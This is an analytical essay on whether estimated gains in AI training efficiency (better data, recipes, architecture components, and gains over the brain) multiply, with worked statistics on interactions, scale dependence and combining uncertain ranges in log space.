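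### Whether the advantages can be combined

In the example, the combined system keeps all 8 OOMs of the brain's advantages. If it can keep only some of them alongside AI's own, headroom falls by one OOM for each OOM lost:

| Brain-only advantages kept | Combined system relative to the brain | Combined system relative to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 OOMs | 4 OOMs above | 8 OOMs above |
| 6 OOMs | 2 OOMs above | 6 OOMs above |
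| 4 OOMs | Equal | 4 OOMs above |
| 0 OOMs | 4 OOMs below | Equal |

Convolutional networks are a good precedent for combining biological ideas with engineered methods. Experiments on the visual cortex of cats inspired their design, as Ott and colleagues recount. Engineers kept the idea of neurons that each respond to a small part of the image, and added exact weight sharing and backpropagation. Pogodin and colleagues also found one case where a mixture did better than a standard convolutional network. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, their locally connected network with frequent sleep-like phases scored 41.6%, against 38.6%.

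Other combinations work but bring little advantage. Al Mubasher and Awad describe a transformer whose units communicate in brief spikes, as neurons do, but that learns through a form of backpropagation. It reached 85.65% on ImageNet, comparable to modest ordinary transformers. Copying a feature of the brain therefore doesn't guarantee the efficiency that goes with it.

Hardware is one reason, because the brain's algorithm evolved together with the hardware that runs it. Al Mubasher and Awad note that today's chips handle large batches of dense arithmetic well but sparse, local updates poorly. If a brain-like method needs 100 times fewer operations but the chip performs them 100 times more slowly, it saves 2 OOMs of FLOP but no time. Al Mubasher and Awad think progress probably requires designing the architecture, learning rule and hardware together. AI researchers could still adapt brain-like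 algorithms to existing chips, but they might lose some of the brain's advantages.

Some advantages might conflict on any hardware. If, as Gwern proposes, the brain generalises well because it trains an enormous network on little data, a developer would have to give up that ability to get the undertraining gain, which comes from training a much smaller network on much more data.

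## Seven data sets crossed with seven model recipes

Nobody can yet test whether the seven gains over the brain multiply, because most of the improvements don't exist. Past improvements to language models are easier to test, since researchers can still train models with old methods on old data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did this with public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data gave a gain of 12.0x and better models a gain of 3.7x. Those multiply to 44x, but their estimate for the two together is only about 15x.

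### The experiment

For each of the seven years, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han chose one published model recipe and one public corpus. A recipe is the training method apart from the text and the compute, including the architecture, the initial weights, the rule for adjusting them and the learning rate. The recipes run from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, a fully open language model.

The data sets range from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens after filtering, taken from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb is far larger because it draws on scrapes of the whole internet. Its developers also used a more sophisticated filter, a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model's performance.

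Patel and Han crossed seven model recipes with seven data sets, making 49 pairs, and trained models with compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. The largest budget is about 1/60,000 of Chinchilla's.

Researchers usually compare models by their loss on a fixed set of text, but when the training data varies, that would unfairly favor a corpus that resembles the test text. Patel and Han instead used OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, although benchmark scores are noisier than loss.

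To convert scores into compute, a researcher plots each pair's score against the logarithm of its training compute. The horizontal distance between two curves gives the multiplier. Suppose a model trained on the new corpus with 10^19 FLOP scores 45, and the curve for the old corpus reaches 45 at 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The new corpus then has a multiplier of 12x. This is an upward gain, and the downward gain is the same if the curves are parallel.

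An upward gain of 12x at 10^19 FLOP depends on a part of the old curve where Patel and Han trained no models. Some points in their analysis are extrapolations of this kind.

### The product and the joint gain

Patel and Han also give yearly rates. The joint rate compares the 2019 recipe and corpus with the 2025 recipe and corpus.

| Improvement | Gain per year | Gain over six years | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
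| Data | 1.51x | 12.0x | 1.08 |
| Models | 1.24x | 3.7x | 0.57 |
| Product of the two | 1.87x | 44x | 1.65 |
| Both together | 1.57x | 15x | 1.18 |

The product is about three times the joint gain, a difference of almost half an order of magnitude. The joint gain is only 1.25 times the gain from data alone.

Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of gain as "mostly independent". Their evidence is that a linear model, which adds one effect for the recipe and one for the data, explains 88% of the variance in OLMES scores. They also publish a grid of the pairs' scores at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP.

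A figure of 88% is not strong evidence against an interaction. In a hypothetical 7 × 7 grid without noise, data and recipes improve steadily from year to year, and all scores rise with the logarithm of compute at the same rate. The newest data alone is worth 12.0x and the newest recipe alone 3.7x, but together they are worth only 15x because they interfere with each other. An additive model still explains 97% of the variance in this grid, even though the product of the separate gains is about three times the actual combined gain.

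The additive model fits so well because lowering its estimates of both effects can account for most of the interference. Its estimated gains are averages over all the pairs in the grid, about 7.0x from data and about 2.1x from the recipe, and they multiply to 15x. Forecasters who want factors that multiply should therefore use such averages, not gains measured from a single starting point.

In the imaginary grid, the interaction accounts for 3% of the variance. In the real one, 12% of the variance is unexplained, and interaction could account for all, some or none of it. Patel and Han trained only one model for each cell, so they cannot separate interaction from random variation between training runs.

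### Why additive scores may not give multiplying gains

Even if the scores added perfectly, the compute gains might not multiply. They would multiply if every pair of data set and recipe gained the same number of points, k, from each tenfold increase in compute. If new data then adds a points to the score and a new recipe adds b, the data is worth a/k OOMs, the recipe b/k and the two together (a + b)/k. The OOMs add, so the gains multiply. With k = 5, a = 5 and b = 3, the gains are 10x, 4x and 40x.

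Suppose the pair with both improvements has a steeper curve and gains 8 points from each tenfold increase in compute. At 10^19 FLOP it is still 8 points ahead of the old pair, so the scores add as before. But cutting its compute tenfold removes that lead, so the downward joint gain is 10x, while the separate gains still multiply to 40x.

A moderate difference in slope would be enough to explain the results. If the scores were exactly additive and the gains were downward, the newest pair's curve would need to be only 40% steeper than the others to account for the gap between 15x and 44x. Epoch AI notes that better data could change the slope.

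Upward gains avoid this problem if the researcher reads them all off the old pair's curve, because the slopes of the other curves then don't matter. But the old curve has to be straight. Suppose it bends upwards, so that the old pair needs 4 times the compute to gain 3 points, 8 times to gain 5 and 16 times to gain 8. If the new recipe adds 3 points, the new data 5 and both together 8, then the recipe is worth 4x and the data 8x. Those multiply to 32x, but the two together are worth only 16x.

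Multiple-choice benchmarks are likely to produce such a curve, because very small models can do little better than guess, and their scores stay flat until they have learned enough. Epoch AI also doubts that a straight line makes sense for benchmark scores. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten small models from a contest that limits the training text to 10 million words. On a test about everyday physical actions, the models scored between 36.1 and 40.7, close to the 37.5 that guessing would give.

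The gap between 15x and 44x could therefore arise even if better data and better recipes raised scores independently. The gap would still be a problem for forecasters, because they multiply compute gains, not scores.

### The baseline for each gain

If the gap is real, its meaning depends on what Patel and Han held fixed when they measured each gain. They could have measured the data gain with the 2019 recipe or the 2025 one, and the model gain with the 2019 corpus or the 2025 one.

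| Recipe used for the 12.0x data gain | Corpus used for the 3.7x model gain | Meaning of a 15x joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2019 | Substitutes: after the data improves, the new recipe adds only 1.25x |
| 2025 | 2025 | Complements: alone, the new data gives 4.1x and the new recipe 1.25x, a product of 5x |
| 2019 | 2025 | Successive gains, which should have multiplied to 15x |
| 2025 | 2019 | Successive gains, which should have multiplied to 15x |

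In the last two cases, the gap would have to come from noise, extrapolation or gains taken from different parts of the curves. The same would be true if Patel and Han had averaged each gain over old and new baselines, because such averages multiply to roughly the joint gain.

They don't say which baselines they used in their description of the methods. The only clue is that they compared the recipes of GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX (an open model from 2022) by loss on FineWeb-Edu, a later collection that *DataDecide* (2025) describes as "focused on educational web pages". If they measured the whole model gain on recent data like this, the first row of the table is wrong, and the improvements are either complements or successive. But a comparison of two recipes is weak evidence about how they calculated the 3.7x.

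So the shortfall doesn't establish that the improvements are substitutes. Two more multipliers would help settle the question, one for the 2019 recipe with the 2025 corpus and one for the 2025 recipe with the 2019 corpus, both relative to the 2019 recipe with the 2019 corpus.

Patel and Han's main conclusion, that data contributed more than models, is less sensitive to the baseline. They describe the data gain as 3.24 times the model gain, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. In OOMs, the data gain is about twice as large. If the improvements are substitutes, data accounts for 92% of the joint gain when it is counted first and 52% when it is counted second. If they are complements, the two percentages swap, so data accounts for at least half in both cases.

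This supports Beren's argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), made a year earlier without detailed evidence. The model gain of 24% a year also fits a separate estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which puts comparable gains in training efficiency at less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the gain from the transformer itself with well-chosen settings.

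### How much could be noise

Small errors in the yearly rates become large over six years. If the data and model rates were each 6% too high and the joint rate 6% too low, the gap would disappear. The data gain would be 8.5x and the model gain 2.6x, for a product of about 22x, compared with a joint gain of about 21x. All three errors would have to widen the gap, but 6% is a small error for noisy benchmarks. Patel and Han's intervals cover one standard deviation, so even if the errors are normally distributed, the true value should fall outside them about a third of the time.

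They used multiple seeds (random starting points for training) to get cleaner bounds on some results, but not for the cells of the grid. This matters more for interactions than for the overall effects of data or recipes. The average score for a corpus draws on seven recipes, so random errors partly cancel. The simplest test for an interaction compares the gain from new data under two recipes, so errors in any of four scores affect the result.

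Yang and colleagues found that differences in starting weights alone could create an apparent interaction. One of their estimates of the interaction between architecture and data was −0.69, which suggested that the two interfered. When they repeated the comparison with matched starting weights, the estimate became +0.07. They trained their models on much less text than Patel and Han did, so the error may not be the same size in Patel and Han's results, but any grid with one seed per cell can contain the same kind of error.

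### What might change at larger scale

Patel and Han expect data improvements to matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose its training text carefully. A large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text and may still learn what is useful. Strictly filtered text also runs out sooner, and a developer with a large budget would have to repeat it dozens of times.

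According to Patel and Han, frontier developers train models on up to 100 times as much data for their size as the compute-optimal Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Strict filtering is therefore a bigger drawback for these developers, since it reduces the amount of text available.

But the part of the data gain that comes from having more text should grow with scale. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best model for 10^19 FLOP trains on about 5.8 billion tokens, which is less than OpenWebText contains. If Patel and Han's runs were close to that ratio, none of them used up the 2019 corpus, and the 12.0x reflects the newer text's content, not its quantity. At 10^22 FLOP, the best model would train on about 180 billion tokens, or 20 passes over OpenWebText. The size of the newer corpora would then be a large advantage, even if filtering them mattered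 less.

The value of better models may also grow with scale, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. An experiment that stops at 10^19 FLOP would miss any growth beyond that point. This may be one reason Patel and Han's joint rate is only 1.57x a year. Among the estimates that Epoch AI collected for pre-training, the lowest central figure is 3x a year, which would compound to more than 700x over six years. Those estimates come mostly from published models trained with far more compute, but their uncertainty is wide. The 95% interval for one of the 3x estimates runs from 1.5x to 64x.

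Patel and Han also think that compute efficiency is the wrong measure of much of the work on models. Training at large scale can fail because the updates to the weights grow out of control or shrink to nothing, or because the chips run out of memory. Many improvements removed such obstacles. FlashAttention, for example, reorganises part of a transformer's calculations so that they run faster and need less memory, which makes longer inputs practical. A multiplier that counts only FLOP captures little of this benefit.

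These improvements make data and models complements at large scale, even if they weren't at 10^19 FLOP. To benefit from a corpus of trillions of tokens, a developer needs a recipe that stays stable through a very long run. If the 2019 recipe breaks down before the end of that run, new data alone gives almost no further gain, but new data with the new recipe may give a very large gain. A multiplier for the recipe might not exist, because no amount of compute would let the old recipe match the new one.

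## Removing components from a modern language model

Patel and Han tested old and new recipes on both old and new data. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer and put older components back into it, one at a time. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the components they tested account for a gain of less than 10x. Multiplying the separate gains also gives a much larger figure than the gain from changing the components together.

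### What each component was worth

The model in these tests had only 3.6 million parameters and trained on 20 tokens of web text per parameter. For every change, the researchers tried at least three learning rates (which set how much each training step adjusts the weights). They recorded how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach.

| Older component | Newer component | What it does | Gain |
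|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU | SwiGLU | Transforms the signals inside each layer | 1.17x |
| Sinusoidal encoding | Rotary encoding | Tells the model where each word stands in the text | 1.44x |
| Normalisation after each layer | Normalisation before each layer | Keeps signals at a steady size | 1.87x |
| LayerNorm | RMSNorm | A simpler way to normalise | 1.09x |
| Inverse square-root schedule | Cosine schedule | Changes the learning rate during training | Under 1.05x |
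| SGD | AdamW | The rule for adjusting the weights | 1.67x |

### Two tests of the product

To measure several changes at once, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer", which is close to the original 2017 design. It has the older version of everything in the table except the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one. It was measured to be 1.33 times as efficient.

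They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM. The product was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x.

This second test adds little to the first. The prediction includes a gain of about 6.1x (21.7 / 3.55) for the step from the LSTM to the retro transformer. Multiplying that by the measured 1.33x for the next step gives 8.1x, close to 7.9x. Nearly all of the excess in the second test is therefore the excess from the first.

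The size of the excess also depends on how the researchers measured the joint gain. The 1.33x and 7.9x come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. In a footnote, they give different figures based on individual training curves:

| Change | Product of separate gains | Joint gain, fitted curves | Joint gain, individual curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retro to modern transformer | 3.55x | 1.33x | 2.7x |
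| LSTM to modern transformer | 21.7x | 7.9x | 5.9x |

The component gains come from a model of a single size, so 2.7x is the more natural figure to compare with their product, 3.55x. The product is then too high by a factor of 1.3 rather than 2.7. The LSTM comparison is also too high by a factor of 1.3 if every step uses individual curves. The step from the LSTM to the retro transformer becomes 5.9/2.7, or 2.2x, and the product is 7.8x against a measured 5.9x. The interaction could therefore be quite small.

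### The Model T engine

Gundlach and colleagues describe the improvements as "sub-multiplicative" and use an analogy to suggest why. A modern car with the engine of a Ford Model T might run far worse than the Model T did, because the old engine doesn't fit the other parts. Treating the whole loss of performance as the value of the modern engine would overestimate that value. Doing the same for every other part and multiplying the results would greatly overestimate how much cars have improved.

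The modern components are complements, meaning that each is worth more alongside other modern components than it would be in an older model. Researcher Steven Byrnes interprets the result the same way in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, describing the retro and modern transformers as two packages, each made of components that worked particularly well together.

The word "sub-multiplicative" can therefore mislead. It is true of the numbers, since the joint gain is below the product. But these are largely leave-one-out measurements, and for complements the leave-one-out product is too high. (The activation function may be an exception, because the paper's appendix also describes the baseline as using GeLU. In that case, the researchers added SwiGLU instead of removing it.)

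If the improvements are complements, adding them one at a time to the retro transformer and multiplying the gains would underestimate the joint gain. Nobody has published that measurement, but we can estimate it with the halfway rule. The rule puts the joint gain of two improvements midway, in OOMs, between the product from adding them singly and the product from removing them singly. It also holds for four improvements if they interact only in pairs. With a joint gain of 2.7x, the product from adding them singly would be 2.7²/3.55, or about 2.1x. With a joint gain of 1.33x, it would be 0.5x, which means that adding the modern components singly would on balance make the retro transformer worse.

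Davidson and Houlden estimate their seven gains one at a time, so the product of those gains is too low if the features of a brain complement each other as the parts of the retro transformer do. For example, a brain that evolved to learn for a few decades might gain little from thousands of years of data unless its learning rule also changed.

Tuning may also contribute to the excess. Developers choose the settings of a modern transformer to suit its modern components. Someone who replaces one component and keeps most of the settings will measure the harm done by bad settings along with the value of the component. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found a large error of this kind when testing a new rule for weight decay in Muon, a recent optimiser. The gain looked roughly ten times as large with the baseline's settings held fixed as it did after tuning.

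When Gundlach and colleagues removed a component, they adjusted only the learning rate. They tuned the complete retro and modern transformers more thoroughly, so some of the gap between 3.55x and 1.33x may come from uneven tuning. They also warn that better settings could shrink the gaps they measured. Other researchers found that SGD performs almost as well as Adam when it is well tuned.

### Experiments with other components

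Evidence from other experiments is mixed. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to a language model with 51 million active parameters:

- mixture-of-experts layers
- the Muon optimiser
- a hybrid design that replaces most of the attention layers
- extra normalisation
- a gate on the output of attention

Testing every combination would have taken 32 models. Sengupta trained 16 of them, each with two random seeds. This design separates the effect of each change from the interactions between pairs, although it can't separate a pair's interaction from a three-way interaction among the other changes.

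Four of the five changes lowered the loss on average. Six of the ten pairwise interactions were larger than the noise; some pairs worked better together and others worse. The gate was the clearest example of how testing changes one at a time can mislead. Added alone to the baseline, it lowered the loss by 0.019, but its average effect across the 16 combinations was almost zero. This may be partly because Sengupta made other layers narrower to make room for the gate.

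The published effects are enough to work out what each change did alone with the first seed:

| Change | Reduction in loss when added alone |
|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | 0.088 |
| Muon | 0.082 |
| Hybrid attention | 0.075 |
| Extra normalisation | 0.024 |
| Gate | 0.019 |
| Sum | 0.288 |
| All five together | 0.219 |

The sum is about a third too high, so as a group these improvements are substitutes. The calculation depends on a single baseline run, and an error in that run would enter the sum five times, but the difference is about four times what the measured noise would produce. The difference is in loss, not compute, and it is modest, which fits Sengupta's conclusion that the large gains mostly combine.

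Reinforcement learning provides a stronger example of changes that substitute for one another. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. It first tested changes to a simple recipe, then combined the best ones and removed them one at a time. In the simple recipe, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the projected final success rate from 52% to 61%. Removing it from the combined recipe made little difference.

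This is probably because two improvements dealt with the same problem. Small numerical errors destabilise training with the older loss functions, and precise arithmetic reduces those errors. The finished recipe also had a new loss function that was less sensitive to them. But the researchers also removed and restored precise arithmetic in a larger mixture-of-experts model and found that it helped there, so a component that looks redundant at one scale may be useful at another.

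These results show that the direction of the error depends on which improvements are combined. An estimate based on a list of gains over the brain could be too high or too low, and we can't tell which from experiments on today's models.

### Gains that grow with compute

If the tested components add so little, something else has to explain the estimate of 22,000x. Gundlach and colleagues found most of the answer in gains that depend on scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size, and fitted this formula to the best results at each level of compute:

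L − 1.9 = A × C^α

The left side is the excess loss above the unavoidable minimum of 1.9. The exponent α is negative, so the excess loss falls as compute C grows.

| Model | Exponent α | Fall in excess loss from ten times the compute | Growth in the modern transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | −0.093 | 19.3% | |
| Retro transformer | −0.089 | 18.5% | 1.1x |
| LSTM | −0.067 | 14.3% | 2.4x |

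The last column follows from the exponents. When a modern transformer gets ten times the compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times, its previous compute to match it, so the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of 2.4. Its advantage over the retro transformer grows by only about 11%, so the gains from improvements to the transformer since 2017 look almost independent of scale in these experiments. If that 11% growth continued for six more orders of magnitude of compute, the advantage would rise from 1.33x to about 2.5x.

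The other scale-dependent gain comes from a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. A rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 put most of any extra compute into larger models. By Gundlach and colleagues' equation, which uses the Chinchilla formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, 1.1 at 10^18, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. A developer who tested the new rule at 10^18 FLOP would have seen almost no benefit.

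Together, the gains come to 3,360x, or about 3.5 OOMs, when extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of those OOMs. The rest is a factor of about 2.7, which matches the product of 1.33x for the four components and 2x for mixture-of-experts models, a figure the researchers took from earlier studies. The earlier estimate of the total is about 6.5 times as large. Better data, better tokenisers and improvements that the researchers didn't test could help to explain the difference.

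The total is very sensitive to the difference between the two exponents, which is only 0.026:

| Assumption | Total gain | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents as fitted | 3,360x | 3.5 |
| Difference 25% smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP unchanged | 485x to 35,860x | 2.7 to 4.6 |
| Difference 25% smaller or larger, with the coefficient A unchanged | 17x to 2.16 million x | 1.2 to 6.3 |

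The middle row is the fairer test, because keeping A unchanged also alters the predicted loss at the scales where the researchers trained their models. Part of the wider range therefore comes from predictions that contradict their measurements. The statistical error in each exponent is at most 0.001, far less than a 25% change in the difference would require. But that error doesn't account for mistakes in tuning, or for the possibility that the curves bend beyond the range of the experiments. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930x.

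Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who led the study behind the 22,000x estimate, largely accepts that scale matters. Ho's main criticism is the length of the extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments stop below 10^17 FLOP while the conclusions extend to about 10^23. Gains might depend on scale differently at larger scales.

### Gains that shrink

A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objected that the field has produced more than 40 innovations and that Gundlach's team tested only six. The commenter estimated that Muon alone gives a gain of about 2x. A member of the team replied that many of the listed innovations came after 2023, when the period they were trying to explain ends.

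Muon also shows that a gain measured in small models can shrink in larger ones. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares ten optimisers, each carefully tuned. The fastest, including Muon, had a 1.4x advantage over AdamW in models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1x in models with 1.2 billion.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) found that a newer version of Muon did better, keeping a 20–30% advantage at 1.2 billion parameters. The advantage grew as training became longer. Small changes to a method can therefore alter both the size of its gain and how the gain depends on scale.

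According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers tested every proposed pre-training change on a series of increasingly large models. They accepted a change only if it reliably saved compute across the series without hurting stability or other test results. The accepted gains are sure to multiply only if the developer adds each accepted change to the baseline before testing the next.

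### Progress relative to what?

Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of mixture-of-experts models that improves by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but by 0% a year when measured against ordinary transformers. Scale dependence explains the difference, because the models vary only in size and training compute, and the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows.

A forecaster who projected 63% a year for six more years would expect another 19x gain. But if compute stopped growing, a developer who already used these transformers would gain nothing. Both rates are correct, but only the second measures what that developer could still gain.

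Byrnes gives a similar example from hardware. Suppose a company triples its number of chips, and the share of their computing power that it can use falls from 60% to 40% because the chips spend more time communicating. Engineers then improve the software and restore the 60%, so the company has three times as much usable compute as it had before buying the chips. If it also counts the engineers' work as a separate 1.5x algorithmic gain, it will wrongly calculate a total gain of 4.5x. The 1.5x is a real gain relative to the period just after the purchase, but the 3x is relative to the period before the purchase and already includes that gain.

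### Headroom at fixed compute

Forethought's model of an intelligence explosion holds compute constant, but historically compute and software grew together. J. Tillman's essay for Forethought uses figures from the first version of Gundlach's paper to separate the two. From 2017 to 2025, with compute growing as it did, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400x, or 4.3 orders of magnitude. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen 155x, or 2.2 orders of magnitude, nearly all of it from replacing the LSTM.

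The fixed-compute figure could be higher if the gain from mixture-of-experts models also grows with scale. Forethought cites one study that estimates this gain at 7x for 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates 20x for 10^20 FLOP. The estimates conflict, but in both studies the gain grows with compute, whereas Gundlach's total uses a constant 2x.

Slower past progress at fixed compute doesn't necessarily mean there is little headroom. Suppose a new architecture only equals the transformer at 10^16 FLOP, but its exponent improves on the transformer's by the same ratio as the transformer's improved on the LSTM's. At ASARA's budget of 10^28 FLOP, the gain would be about 45,000x. That number means little because it extrapolates over 12 orders of magnitude, but it shows how a single discovery could provide a large gain without any growth in compute. Forethought therefore thinks scale dependence could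 make a software explosion either more or less likely. Scale dependence implies slower past progress at fixed compute, but it also makes the past a poorer guide to which algorithms might work at larger budgets.

Finding such an algorithm may require large experiments. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports small-scale tests and a review of earlier work that broadly agree with Gundlach's results. Three improvements that help at any scale gave a combined 3.5x gain in a model with 165 million parameters, whereas the transformer gives 10x to 50x or more at large scale. One of the three is FlashAttention, so the 3.5x isn't purely a saving in FLOPs. Davidson replies that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest ones. Josephson accepts part of this,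 but points out that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of advanced chips.

Ho expects the need for training compute to be a serious obstacle to an explosion, but not enough to rule one out. Ho thinks it may be less of an obstacle to improving data. Epoch AI's early 2026 essay notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

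Forecasters can't multiply estimated gains over the brain if the estimates were made for different compute budgets or from mismatched baselines. If one of the seven gains grew with compute as fast as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, it would be about 36 times larger at ASARA's budget than at the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime. A gain from better data could shrink over the same range, as it does when good data is scarce.

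They could avoid some of this by measuring how much the best model improves each year at several fixed budgets. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes a rough attempt using 19 narrow ranges of training compute between about 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. The yearly improvement varied from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its capability scale, with a median of about 0.4. Davidson had found no data on these upward gains. Most of the ranges contain fewer than ten models, too few to show whether the gain depends on the budget.

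## Combining the seven ranges in log space

Even if the seven gains over the brain had the same baseline and compute budget and did not overlap, a forecaster would still have to combine seven wide ranges into one. Davidson and Houlden multiplied the seven low estimates together, then the seven high ones, and got 4 and 14 OOMs. These are the smallest and largest totals the ranges allow. To judge which totals are likely, the forecaster needs to know what each range means and whether the errors in the estimates tend to go in the same direction.

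### Why the factors add as logarithms

Because OOMs are logarithms, the forecaster can add the seven gains and use the ordinary rules for combining errors in a sum.

Logarithms also suit the way people are uncertain about these gains. Someone who guesses that better data is worth 3x to 300x probably thinks of 30x as the middle, because it is ten times the low estimate and a tenth of the high one. The ordinary average of 3 and 300 is about 150, which is about 50 times the low estimate and about half the high one.

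Using ordinary midpoints instead of logarithmic ones would add more than 3 OOMs to the central estimate without any new evidence. For the undertraining gain of 10x to 100,000x, the ordinary midpoint is about 50,000x and the logarithmic midpoint is 1,000x. Multiplying the ordinary midpoints of all seven ranges gives 10^12.2, while multiplying the logarithmic midpoints gives about 10^9.

### From seven ranges to one

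Davidson and Houlden don't give the probability that a gain falls outside its range. They introduce several ranges with "maybe" and describe the data-quality range as "at least 3X and plausibly 300X".

We can reasonably read each range as an 80% interval, with a 10% chance that the true gain is above it and a 10% chance that it is below. If the errors are independent, the chance that all seven gains exceed their high estimates is then one in ten million. The total could still pass 14 OOMs if a few gains far exceeded their ranges, but this is also unlikely.

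If the errors are independent, their variances add. If the seven distributions also have roughly the same shape, the forecaster can estimate the width of the total range by adding the seven widths in quadrature, which means squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. The centre of the total is the sum of the seven centres, whether or not the errors are correlated.

The first two entries have centres of 3 and 0.75 OOMs, which add to 3.75. Their widths are 4 and 0.5 OOMs, which combine to √(4² + 0.5²), or 4.03. The combined range therefore extends about 2 OOMs on each side of 3.75, from 1.7 to 5.8. The table continues this calculation for the other entries.

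| Gain added | Its range (OOMs) | Running centre | All lows to all highs | Correlation of 0.5 | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough data | 1–5 | 3 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| Relevant data | 0.5–1 | 3.75 | 1.5–6 | 1.6–5.9 | 1.7–5.8 |
| Data quality | 0.5–2.5 | 5.25 | 2–8.5 | 2.5–8.0 | 3.0–7.5 |
| Physical constraints | 0.5–2 | 6.5 | 2.5–10.5 | 3.2–9.8 | 4.1–8.9 |
| Human variation | 0.5–1 | 7.25 | 3–11.5 | 3.8–10.7 | 4.9–9.6 |
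| Fundamental improvements | 0.5–1.5 | 8.25 | 3.5–13 | 4.5–12.0 | 5.8–10.7 |
| Coordination | 0.5–1 | 9 | 4–14 | 5.1–12.9 | 6.6–11.4 |

The correlated column uses a more general formula. If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the combined width W is:

W² = (1 − ρ) × (sum of the squared widths) + ρ × (sum of the widths)²

The widths add up to 10 OOMs, and their squares add up to 24. With no correlation, W is the square root of 24, or 4.9 OOMs. With full correlation, W is 10 OOMs, the range from all lows to all highs. With a correlation of 0.5, W² is 62, halfway between 24 and 100, so W is 7.9 OOMs.

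If each of the seven ranges is an 80% interval and the errors follow a normal distribution, the combined range is also an 80% interval. The formula then gives the chance of passing any particular total:

| Correlation between gains | 80% range for the total | Chance of more than 10 OOMs | Chance of more than 14 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6–11.4 | 30% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.1–12.9 | 37% | 5% |
| 1 | 4–14 | 40% | 10% |

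The ranges might instead be hard limits, with every value inside them equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The total must then lie between 4 and 14 OOMs. If the gains are independent, the range of 6.6 to 11.4 OOMs still contains the total about 92% of the time.

The undertraining gain accounts for 16 of the 24 units of squared width, or two thirds of the variance in the independent case. If it were known to be exactly 3 OOMs, the combined range would shrink to between 7.6 and 10.4 OOMs. Relevance, human variation and coordination together contribute only 3% of the variance, so better estimates of them would barely narrow the combined range, although they could still move its centre.

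### How correlated the errors are

Nobody has measured the correlation between these errors, but there are two reasons to expect it to be positive. Davidson collected guesses through interviews, and a person who is optimistic about one kind of improvement is probably optimistic about others. A mistake about how well the brain already learns would also push several estimates in the same direction.

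Some errors could be negatively correlated. Suppose an expert is confident that the best algorithm would be 100x better than the brain's, but doesn't know how much of that comes from escaping physical constraints rather than from fundamental improvements. If the expert overestimates one, they will underestimate the other, so the combined gain is less uncertain than either part. The forecaster would do better to ask that expert for a single range covering both.

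Because these influences work in opposite directions, a correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. But it is hard to defend treating seven guesses about the same brain as either independent or fully correlated.

### What a correction for overlap would do

Davidson and Houlden's published range of 4 to 10 OOMs is centred on 7, compared with 9 for the original list. Their cut therefore reduced the central estimate by a factor of 100 and narrowed the range from 10 OOMs wide to 6.

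A width of 6 OOMs is reasonable, since the formula gives that width for a correlation of about 0.16. But a range of that width around the original centre would run from 6 to 12 OOMs. Lowering it to 4 to 10 means subtracting 2 OOMs from the centre, which is justified only if the gains overlap or tend to be substitutes.

A principled correction would lower the centre for overlap and use the correlation only to set the width. For example, suppose the entry for data quality already includes all of the gain from relevance, and fundamental improvements already include all of the gain from human variation. Removing the two duplicates lowers the centre by 1.5 OOMs:

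| Estimate | Centre | Full correlation | Correlation of 0.5 | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven entries | 9 | 4–14 | 5.1–12.9 | 6.6–11.4 |
| Five entries, duplicates removed | 7.5 | 3–12 | 3.9–11.1 | 5.1–9.9 |

The range for five entries with a correlation of 0.5 happens to be close to the published 4 to 10. Davidson and Houlden got their range by lowering only the top end, whereas removing the duplicates lowers both ends. Their range may be about right, even though their method wouldn't reliably produce a good answer.

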